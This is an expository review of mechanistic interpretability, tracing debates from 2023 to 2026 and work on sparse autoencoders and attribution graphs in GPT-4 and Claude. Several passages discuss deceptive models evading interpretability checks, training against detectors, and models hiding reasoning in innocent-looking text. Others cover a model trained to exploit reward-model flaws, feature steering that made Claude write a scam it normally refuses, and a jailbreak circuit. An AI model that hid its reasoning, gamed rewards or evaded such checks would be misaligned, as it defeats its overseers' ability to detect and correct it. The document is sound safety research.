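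Checking that people understand the features would be a separate expense. The strict test runs the network on activations predicted from written descriptions. Done naively, it takes one prediction for every feature at every token, or about 410 million predictions for 100,000 features and a text of 4,096 tokens. Bricken and colleagues estimated the cost at $12,500 to $25,000, which is roughly 3 to 6 cents per thousand predictions. The upper end matches what OpenAI charged per thousand tokens of the original GPT-4's output.

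A fair test would need many texts. Using a thousand texts would cost $12.5 million to $25 million for just one layer, and ten times that with a dictionary of a million features.

These projections assumed the most naive method and 2023 prices, and Bricken and colleagues expected that approximations might exist. In their own, less demanding test, they had already taken a shortcut by having Claude predict a feature's activations for sixty examples in a single response. Prices also fell quickly. At the rate Erdil gives for GPT-4o in late 2024, the same 410 million predictions would have cost about $4,100.

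## The 2023 dispute over whether the distance could be closed

How much falling prices mattered depended on what other obstacles remained. In October 2023, Anthropic announced its one-layer results in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* and wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was, for the first time, "engineering rather than science". If so, money and effort might close most of the remaining distance.

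Many people disagreed. Some thought researchers had explained only what was easy to explain. Others doubted that explanations would come in time, or would help much if they did. Much of the argument took place in blog posts and their comments, where people sometimes conceded more than they would have in a paper.

### Was the rest engineering?

Five months before the announcement, Olah (2023) still argued in *Interpretability Dreams* that a scientific problem had to be solved first. Superposition hid the features of language models, and researchers could not study how millions of features fit together until they could find them. He warned that nearly everything in the note was speculative.

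The sparse autoencoder seemed to remove this obstacle. Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the field's agenda would now depend on solving a hard problem of engineering and scale, the kind that frontier AI companies are good at. Their claim assumes that superposition is real, that an autoencoder finds the features the model uses, and that both remain true as models grow. Their evidence for the last assumption was Cunningham and colleagues' results on Pythia and some preliminary results of their own.

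Their paper was more cautious than the company's announcement. The cost was uncertain, and they had no systematic way to recognise good features, describing themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. They also expected that even a perfect set of features would leave at least one fundamental barrier: turning a huge number of small findings into an understanding of the whole model. The engineering claim is therefore much more plausible for finding features than for using them to understand a model.

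Olah hoped that features would be organised, so that even a very large number of them could be easy to understand, as a database with millions of entries can be. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a simple case, since they differ only in orientation and the weights between them follow the same pattern. Some neurons in language models seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such a neuron for each of 1,000 tokens in each of 50 languages, one sentence would describe all 50,000 neurons.

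Olah also hoped that related features would be more closely connected to each other than to unrelated ones, so that researchers could map the network from its weights. In image models with built-in branches, similar neurons do gather in the same branch, and a small experiment suggested that similar groups form without branches too. But the pattern broke down in later layers, and Olah had little comparable evidence from language models. He blamed superposition for both problems, which is reasonable, but the hope remained largely untested in language models, where it mattered most.

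Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, had raised a different kind of objection in February 2023. In his 12-post series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, he asked why a field meant to help make powerful AI safe had produced so few tools that engineers use on real problems. He thought researchers picked their clearest examples, studied tasks that were too easy, and needed a lot of expert labour to explain even those.

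One of Casper's examples was the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts. He argued that the images Olah and colleagues had published were unusually clear, and that random images from a deep layer of a similar network are much harder to describe. He added in passing that the car fronts looked to him more like pool tables. More than three years later, the *Hindustan Times* reported that the neuron does respond to pool tables.

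Casper's objection to easy tasks is stronger. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with an ordinary program. But a person can write a program for modular addition or for choosing the right name in a sentence, so they have a good idea of what to look for in the network. Casper thought that the hard part of mechanistic interpretability was coming up with the hypothesis, and that researchers had avoided it by choosing tasks with obvious solutions. The failures that people fear in advanced AI will probably not have such simple mechanisms.

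Casper also warned that a circuit can perform a task without being the mechanism the whole model uses. Earlier research had shown that one can "train" a network by deleting only the parameters that don't help with a task. A search that removes everything unnecessary might likewise create a small working network instead of finding one that was already there. The ablation tests on the name circuit in GPT-2 small partly address this, and he praised them. He also thought the studies of curve detectors and modular addition left little doubt about how those networks work.

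He wanted evidence that the explanations were useful. A good explanation should let someone predict how a model will handle new inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with something simpler. Filan (2023) interviewed him that May about a benchmark he had helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojan horses, behaviours someone has deliberately hidden in a network.

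The Anthropic paper partly answered these criticisms. Adam Jermyn blindly rated a random sample of features, which makes the complaint about selective examples much weaker. However, the model was about as small as a language model can be, and nobody had used its features to solve a problem engineers faced.

Casper's criticism also had some support within the leading laboratories. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* extended it to nearly the whole case for the field. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended interpretability in the comments, but wrote that he was less excited than before about manually analysing circuits for algorithmic tasks. He preferred practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a researcher who doesn't really understand the model will fail at them. Some of his colleagues disagreed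 and thought it better to work on superposition directly.

### Do larger models get easier to read?

Olah had suggested as early as 2019 that models might become harder to understand and then easier as they grew more capable. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones rely on muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for clean ones. As models approach human ability, their concepts should become crisper and more like ours, but those of models far beyond human ability may become alien again.

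The reason for optimism is that the world has its own structure. If a concept such as "tree" or "promise" helps people predict what happens next, it should help a network too, and a larger network has more room to represent it separately. Some results fit this idea. Olah pointed to more abstract families of features in a model trained on both images and text, and expected language models to contain families for emotions and well-known people. A network trained only on sequences of Othello moves turned out to represent the state of the board. One commenter on Segerie's essay thought the most striking finding in interpretability was this kind of match between a network and the source of its data.

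But the researchers already knew what an Othello board was, so they knew what to look for. A model that is better than people at chemistry or persuasion may depend on concepts that nobody has a word for. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, where he warned that an AI "does not think like you do". Segerie thought this depended partly on training. He expected models that learned from human writing to be much easier to oversee than models that learned from scratch by trial and error.

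Casper's more concrete reason for doubt was that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a completely different answer. He thought it likely that in most such cases the classifier is using patterns that people can't see but that help it predict the right label. If so, part of what makes a network accurate has no simple description in human terms, and a more capable network may find more of these patterns.

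Even if every concept in a model is clear, there may be too many of them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in a comment on Segerie's essay that an adequate explanation could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, he calculated that this would be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Someone reading full time would need more than three years to read it. Greenblatt gave no derivation for the factor of 1,000, and families of features might allow much more compression. But an explanation of this length would be of little use unless people could query it instead of reading it.

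The optimists and Greenblatt could both be right, because the optimists were mostly talking about how clear each part is, and Greenblatt about how long the whole explanation is. The 2023 evidence concerned only the parts and was not very encouraging. GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored lower when the neurons came from larger models, and people understood the units of large image models no better than those of small ones. (Cammarata's claim that neurons become narrower and easier to recognise as models grow came three years later.) These results don't refute Olah's suggestion, since the muddled stretch he described might have included all of these models, but the suggestion will be hard to test until someone has a measure of clarity that works across very different models.

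### Whether AI could do the work

If the explanation of a large model has to be enormous, people will need help producing it. Suppose explaining some behaviour in GPT-2 small takes six months, and the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the same job would take more than 7,000 years. If each doubling of the model's size instead added only one month, the job would take about 14 months longer than for GPT-2 small. A commenter on Casper's posts proposed roughly this goal, that human labour should barely grow with the size of the network, whether or not people still take part.

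Casper argued that automating the invention of hypotheses was the only mechanistic interpretability work that AI safety researchers should prioritise. He expected this to be hard because it amounts to translating a network into a program, and automatic translation is difficult even between ordinary programming languages.

Olah considered the neuron descriptions by Bills and colleagues an interesting proof of concept. AI was improving exponentially, and interpretability might only be able to keep up by using AI. He still preferred interpretability that people could do themselves, if possible. He compared the alternative to the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map without two neighbouring countries sharing one. Computers have proved it, but no person can follow the whole proof.

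He admitted that part of this preference was aesthetic. His more serious reason was that an AI used to check other AIs might itself be untrustworthy. He thought there were probably ways around this, but that many would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. If an interpretability check and a set of behavioural tests each miss one dangerous model in ten, and they fail independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. If both depend on the same unreliable AI, as many as one in ten could get past both, and the second check would then add nothing.

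The comparison with the theorem overlooks that a computer can check every step of a proof, while no equivalent check exists for an explanation of a network. Researchers can test an individual claim without trusting its author, by changing the feature and watching what the model does. They would find it much harder to notice that an AI had left a dangerous feature out of its report. Olah's compromise, in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts, therefore works only if people can tell which parts are important.

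Segerie thought the plan was dangerous even if the AI was honest. An AI that could rewrite GPT-4 as clean, commented code would already be beyond human ability, so the danger would exist by the time the AI was good enough to help. Others could then use the code to make AI more efficient, and perhaps to let it improve itself.

This is a good objection to relying on a complete automatic translation, but weaker against more modest uses of AI, because describing a single feature and testing the description is much easier than rewriting a whole model. Neel Nanda had included a version of the plan in a list of 20 ways interpretability might help, in which trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability would use interpretability tools to examine stronger ones. Nobody had tried anything close to this in 2023, when Bills and colleagues used a strong model to describe a much weaker one.

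### Would the explanations be complete, and early enough?

Olah wanted to be able to claim that a model will never lie or manipulate people on any input, even one unlike anything in training. Developers normally measure how well a model does on average. Nobody can test every input, but he thought a complete list of the model's features might give researchers a way to reason about everything it could do. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

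Segerie considered this strategy, known as enumerative safety, doomed from the start because a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A model with a feature that represents guns may be planning to use a gun, or it may just be able to recognise one in a photograph. The properties that worry people, such as a model's skill at hacking or knowledge of its own situation, depend on many features together, most of which are harmless and useful. For example, knowing the date and what the user wants contributes to a model's awareness of its situation, but a model also needs that knowledge to be a good assistant.

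He also pointed out that some of a system's behaviour comes from outside it. A model might contain no information about poison but follow whatever recipe book it finds, so inspecting its parameters would not reveal what it was going to make.

Deception is harder still. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who compared a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plans for a jungle. The robot may never have thought about jungles, but we can infer little from that about how it would behave in one. Similarly, a model may behave well because it has concluded that pleasing its overseers is a good general strategy. It would have no hidden plot to find, yet might still seize power given the opportunity. Hubinger had divided interpretability into eight levels of ambition. In Segerie's reading, only levels seven and eight would help against deception, and the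 field had reached level two.

Yudkowsky's list also includes a problem with using interpretability tools in training. If developers train a model until a tool stops detecting bad thoughts, they reward the model for not having such thoughts, but they also reward it for having them in a form the tool can't detect. Segerie wrote that he had tried to criticise this point and others in the list, mostly without success. The problem doesn't apply to a tool that developers use only to check the finished model, although they may be tempted to keep retraining until the model passes.

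Greenblatt thought mechanistic interpretability would be useful only if its explanations met a very ambitious standard of completeness. He proposed that researchers should be able to explain 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. Roughly, a model rebuilt from the explanation should perform as well as one trained with 90% of the original's compute.

This is an extremely high standard. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their models, Chinchilla trained with 90% of its compute would have a loss only about 0.004 higher. If the baseline is again a loss of 10, that is 99.95% of the loss recovered. Greenblatt said only that the figure would be well above 99%. For comparison, he thought the work on curve detectors explained about half the loss, which he guessed was well under 10% of what training had put in. After four refinements, Redwood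 Research's explanation of a circuit in a two-layer model recovered 86% of the loss.

Greenblatt's own view was more favourable to methods that start from a high-level question and look inside the model for the answer, because they don't need this kind of completeness. He and Nanda discussed the field's prospects again that December with Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka, in a public dialogue called *How Useful Is Mechanistic Interpretability?*

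Shah rejected the assumption that an explanation must be nearly complete before it helps. He expected interpretability to provide new abilities that could be built into other safety methods. In one method, two AIs debate a question so that a person can judge the answer. If each AI could point to what the other was "thinking about" internally, the judge would have evidence beyond their arguments. Researchers might also use interpretability to investigate why a serious incident happened, for example whether a model had deceived its users or simply not known something.

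Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, objected to this style of argument. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying astronomy. Segerie answered that this reasoning would justify any research, so people still had to compare the difficulties of particular approaches. Segerie has a point, especially if time is short, because although astronomy did prove useful, nobody could have relied on it to do so by a particular time.

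Segerie had argued that interpretability mostly explains discoveries after other people have made them. Researchers first noticed grokking, the delayed jump in a network's accuracy, and only then worked out what the network was doing. Olah's example of a small mechanism with large effects was the induction head, which produces a bump in a language model's loss curve as it forms. But Segerie pointed out that anyone who measured the loss could see the bump, and that a simple copying test would show the new ability.

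Finding a problem early doesn't solve it either. Segerie quoted an argument by Shah about auditing a finished model. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If it shows that the model is dangerous, the developer won't release it, but a less careful competitor may release a similar one. I think one could call this too pessimistic about evidence, since a convincing demonstration might persuade competitors or governments to stop. Segerie accepted that as a possible benefit, but thought there were more direct ways to achieve it.

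His practical complaint was that too many people were working on interpretability. Of 16 final projects at a training programme for AI safety researchers in June 2023, 14 were about interpretability. Someone who had helped run the programme replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, not to reduce risk. Ngo agreed that junior researchers probably overemphasized the subject, but still considered it the best route to understanding how deep learning works.

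Hubinger also replied in the comments on Segerie's essay, saying that the quotations from him gave only part of his view. He wrote that the alternatives to interpretability looked even harder to him. He also expected governments to rely on safety tests of AI models, and thought that good tests would probably require interpretability. A later response, *Against Blanket Arguments Against Interpretability*, grants that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt. It adds that an objection to the entire field has the difficult task of showing that interpretability would make no noticeable difference in the vast majority of plausible futures.

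### Ways round the problem

Some researchers thought it was possible to make models safer without explaining them from the bottom up. In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Andy Zou and colleagues started from concepts that people care about, such as honesty, and looked for patterns across a whole layer of activations. In its simplest form, the method uses pairs of prompts, one asking the model to be honest and the other asking it to lie. If $h(x)$ is the residual stream at some layer for prompt $x$, the average difference gives a direction for honesty, and adding a multiple of it changes the model's behaviour:

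$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\big), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are the honest and dishonest prompts of pair $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method does not require knowing which heads or neurons produced the difference.

Olah had explained in May why he distrusted this kind of shortcut. Suppose a researcher expects an image model to contain a detector for dog heads and trains a simple classifier to find it. The classifier may succeed one layer too early, where the model has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but hasn't yet combined them, and the researcher would have evidence for a dog-head detector that isn't there. Steering gives more than correlational evidence, but as with the swaps in Alpaca, a direction can change the model's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the direction's label.

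Segerie had also considered this kind of steering. He liked the idea that one might redirect a model's goals without understanding the rest of it, and he found an experiment on a maze-solving network promising. But he doubted that steering achieved much more than a well-chosen prompt. He asked whether taking a deceptive model's activations on a joyful prompt, subtracting those on a sad prompt, and adding the difference to its activations would just produce a joyful deceptive model.

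Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the representation engineering paper, has since become one of the best-known critics of the bottom-up approach. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* sets out the case against it. According to Glitchwire's summary in *Rethinking Mechanistic Interpretability in AI*, Hendrycks thinks people can make models safer and easier to control even if they never fully understand them. He also suspects that mechanistic work appeals to researchers partly because they like tidy theories. Olah would probably admit to some of this, since his own note ends with a section on beauty.

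Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro took almost the opposite approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (September 2023). They wanted powerful AI to come with a mathematical proof that it meets its safety requirements. Finding such a proof might take a powerful AI, but a short, simple program can check it, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. Interpretability would help by extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

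This would deal with Olah's worry about trusting the helper. But somebody would still have to define mathematically what it means not to harm or manipulate people. And Segerie thought that rewriting a frontier model as code would require an AI beyond human ability. Casper was sceptical about proofs for neural networks in general. Methods for proving simple properties of them had existed for years without entering ordinary engineering, and networks still failed in unexpected ways after tiny changes to their inputs.

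Segerie preferred to avoid needing to look inside models at all. He didn't think a language model could plan a takeover while producing a single token. He expected that the first models of human ability would have to write out much of their reasoning, and that people could read it. Fabien Roger, who had worked out this idea, gave it a 20% chance of being right, and Segerie gave it about 60%. Segerie wanted developers to keep the reasoning readable by avoiding training that encourages models to hide messages in innocent-looking text. Hubinger was sceptical because a model doesn't have to write its deception down in a form that anyone else can read.

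### What people said later

Segerie later reviewed his own essay. He was still glad to have written it and still agreed with its priorities, but thought some of its claims were now wrong. He had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. He had doubted both in August 2023, when he found Anthropic's dictionary learning work unconvincing and wasn't sure that steering counted as interpretability.

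Nanda moved towards the critics' view of what the field could achieve. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely, but now saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. His expectations had shifted from a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal". He had given up the goal for which Greenblatt set his standard, and his new position was close to the one Shah defended in 2023.

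By then the two camps were also working together. Casper, Nanda, Tegmark and several people from Anthropic co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025. Its title doesn't suggest that any of them thought only engineering remained.

At Anthropic, the emphasis had shifted to whether interpretability would advance in time. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He asked people to help interpretability "win the race" with AI's growing power. His essay is more optimistic than Segerie's, but he accepts that understanding could come too late.

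A position paper called *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the field should stop pursuing complete understanding and judge its progress by results on safety problems, much as Casper had wanted. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this leaves researchers with the extra burden of looking inside a model while they compete with simpler methods that don't, and that the work that survives will be whatever beats those methods, even if nobody has learned anything about how the model works. According to Astral Codex Ten, the field changed direction because attempts to use the new maps of models' features for jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods, and researchers gave up hope that a single technique would be enough.

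## The same methods applied to GPT-4 and Claude

Researchers soon tried sparse autoencoders on the kind of model that the 2023 dispute was about. Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time, in May 2024, and OpenAI published features from GPT-4 that June. The method found millions of features in each model, and many of them made sense. But the features accounted for much less of either model than the optimists of 2023 had hoped.

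### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI, so they could record GPT-4's activations. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features to reconstruct the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens of text in 64-token pieces.

Gao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on activations, which makes every activation too small, with a rule called TopK. The autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error:

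$$f = \text{TopK}(W_e(x - b_d)), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Suppose four features at right angles have strengths of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.3 at some token. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the older kind of autoencoder would give them activations of 4.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, while a TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ would give 5, 3, 0 and 0. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, regardless of how much there is to describe.

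Up to 90% of features died during training when Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary by starting each feature with the same direction for detection and reconstruction, and by training dead features to reconstruct what the active ones left out.

The reconstruction error fell predictably as the dictionary grew. If 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation vector, the error with $n$ features, $k$ of them active at a time, was approximately

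$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, because the second does not depend on $n$. With 32 active features per token, the formula gives an error of 0.36 for a million features, 0.30 for 16 million and 0.25 for a billion, and the error never falls below 0.20. Allowing 128 active features lowers this minimum only to 0.18.

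On this formula, about a fifth of the variation would stay unexplained however many features were listed. This floor is an extrapolation, and at first the researchers weren't sure there should be one. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. Either would be a problem for Olah's hope of listing every feature in a model, because the list can only be complete if the features account for all of the activations.

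OpenAI also had a series of smaller models with the same design as GPT-4, which made it possible to see how the difficulty grows with size. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary helped them less. This is one of the few direct measurements of whether big models are harder to take apart, and it supports the pessimists. (It concerns the number of features needed, though, and Olah's suggestion was about how clear each one is.)

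When GPT-4 ran on this reconstruction, it only matched a model trained with 10% of its compute, far below the 90% that Greenblatt wanted from an explanation people could understand. The 10% also includes the contribution of features that nobody can interpret. A large fraction of randomly sampled activations did not yet have one clear meaning, especially in GPT-4, though the researchers thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this.

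The researchers tried a low-compute version of the stricter test, in which a model runs on activations predicted from explanations. A program described each feature as a set of short token patterns with wildcards, and they used these patterns to predict the activations at one layer of GPT-2 small. The model then did better than a table of which token tends to follow which, though that is a weak baseline even for GPT-2 small.

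### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not published. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active at a typical token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But the share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest autoencoder to 35% and then 65% in the larger ones. The largest had only about 12 million working features, 11 times as many as the smallest, though it was 32 times the size.

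The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on average for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in every language the researchers show, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It tracks a subject, unlike the Arabic feature in Anthropic's one-layer model, which tracked a script.

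Another feature responds to mistakes in computer code. It was active at a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not at the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active when a program divided by zero. When the researchers held the feature at three times its highest normal activation on correct code, Claude produced an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on code with a real bug, Claude gave the result the code would have produced without the bug.

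They steered the model in the same way with many other features. When they turned up a feature for addition, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. Setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, and doing the same with a feature for scam emails made it write a scam that it normally refused to write.

This is much better evidence than a description score, particularly since Heap and colleagues later got high description scores from untrained networks. Nobody had chosen these features for their effect on the output, and the effects still matched. However, setting activations to five or ten times their maximum puts the model in a state that no text would produce. The experiments show that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that it does so at the strengths that occur when the model processes text normally.

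One experiment shows why researchers might want a dictionary of features instead of a list of concepts chosen in advance. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, although a transformer's design doesn't allow it to forget on request. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they held that feature at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget it. They say they might not have thought to look for this feature.

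The dictionaries also contained features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. The researchers warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent the concept of lying, or be capable of lying, without actually lying. Segerie had made nearly the same objection in 2023, using the example of a feature for guns.

### What the dictionaries left out, and what the rest would cost

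Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the dictionary of 34 million features.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often people write about it. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In a dictionary with N working features, a concept that occurred about once in N tokens had a roughly even chance of having a feature. For the dictionary with 12 million working features, that was once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features, more than 80 times as many, to have a separate feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens.

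(A missing feature doesn't always mean missing information. A feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State together identify New York City.)

Finding those extra features would take far more compute, because the compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of text. Templeton and colleagues expected the amount of text to grow in proportion to the number of features, since rare features need more text to appear often enough. Eighty times as many features would then take roughly 7,000 times as much compute. In OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4, the text required grew more slowly, as the 0.65th power of the number of features, which lowers the multiple to about 1,500. Gao and colleagues noted that this trend can't continue forever, because each feature would eventually get almost no training.

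By contrast, training one dictionary for one layer took little compute. If GPT-4's residual stream is as wide as GPT-3's, which OpenAI has never confirmed, the autoencoder trained on it has nearly 400 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training that autoencoder took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, or 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. This figure excludes the compute used to run GPT-4 to collect the activations.

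Both 2023 predictions were partly right. Anthropic had said that the next main obstacle was engineering, and within eight months engineering was enough to extract millions of features from a commercial model. Bricken and colleagues had also thought that training an autoencoder could take more compute than training the model it describes. Templeton and colleagues reached the same conclusion about finding a complete set of features. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" even for the one layer they studied, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude had. Since no company would pay for that, they called for significantly more efficient algorithms, which is again a scientific problem.

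They also listed other scientific problems. They could measure the reconstruction error and sparsity they trained a dictionary on, but not whether the dictionary was good. Some features may be spread over several layers. A dictionary for one layer lists the features present there but doesn't explain how the model computed them or what it does with them next.

### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

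Anthropic's next large project studied those missing steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025) described a way to follow a single answer through a model, feature by feature. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's smallest commercial model.

Unlike an autoencoder, a transcoder receives what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it can take the layer's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a version in which a feature detected at one layer can add to the output of that layer and all later ones:

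$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_e^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of its MLP layer. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because features can write to several layers, one feature can replace a chain of nearly identical ones. For Haiku, the researchers used 30 million features across all layers.

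Replacing every MLP layer in this way produces a "replacement model". The replacement for an 18-layer test model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. Barez and colleagues rightly cite this figure as a limitation, but Ameisen and colleagues made the test harder by leaving out every token that the original had predicted with at least 80% confidence. The two models presumably agree more often on ordinary text.

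To study one prompt, they made the replacement model match the original exactly by adding an error term wherever the features failed to reproduce the original, and by fixing the attention weights at the values the original had used. On that prompt, one feature's influence on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. A program calculates these influences and draws them as an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections, so the program keeps only the ones that matter most to the answer. This removes about nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. People then group and label the remaining features.

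Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could have worked this out in two steps, or learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training data. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for the word "capital" to activate features that make the model say "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both methods.

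The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Their method of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and Haiku's internal activations, so they gave most weight to changes in the output. The "Sacramento" answer is hard to explain unless Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step.

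In a second, more surprising example, Haiku had to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" at that point made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". The researchers found planned words like these in about half the poems they tried.

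All of this concerns what the MLP layers do. The graphs take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. The name circuit in GPT-2 small does explain attention, though not the MLP layers. An attribution graph for "Mary and John" would probably miss the most interesting part of that circuit, which is what the S-inhibition heads do.

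### A quarter of the prompts, at an hour or two each

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is only an impression, but it is useful because researchers rarely report how often they fail. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the two papers, Anthropic acknowledges that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

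By then, the analysis took much less human work. The Chinchilla analysis had taken many months and covered part of one behaviour. With a transcoder already trained, an experienced person could spot the main mechanisms in a Haiku graph in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, though checking it by experiment could take longer. This is close to what one of Casper's readers had asked for in 2023, that human work should barely grow with the size of the network. But each graph explains the choice of one token in one prompt, and nobody knows how many graphs it would take to cover a model.

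More recent work has automated much of what people did by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features in a graph and had it sort them into groups. For 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the intermediate step. They then had it label 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and used another model to pick out the interesting ones for people to check. At the earlier rate, the labeling would have taken a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped features by what influences them and what they influence, instead of by the text that activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets harmful advice out of a model trained to refuse it.

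These results are encouraging for people who expected AI to do most of the interpretability work. But Casper's objection to easy tasks still applies to the 97 out of 100 result, because everyone knows in advance that the intermediate step is a state. The Wikipedia experiment is a better test of discovery, but Patel and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. The experiment also relies on a model to pick out what is interesting, which was the weak point of Olah's compromise in 2023.

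The Haiku project also included a safety study, in which Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so when asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said chocolate. The researchers found that features for these flaws were active in every conversation with a user, even when the flaws were irrelevant to the subject. Suppressing these features changed the soup answer to "vegetables". But the graph showed that most of the push towards chocolate came from elsewhere, apparently from a habit of mentioning chocolate in any recipe.

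That is a success at finding a hidden goal by looking inside a model, and Segerie had doubted that the field would get that far. But the researchers knew what the goal was before they looked. They write that their method would very probably miss the important computation in many other cases, so finding nothing wrong with a dangerous model should be only slightly reassuring. By that standard, the guarantee Olah wanted, that a model never lies on any input, was about as far away in 2025 as in 2023.

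### Probes, and the competition from simpler methods

Casper had wanted tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on the practical task of recognising harmful requests. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations using labelled examples. The probes did better than the autoencoder's features, so the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

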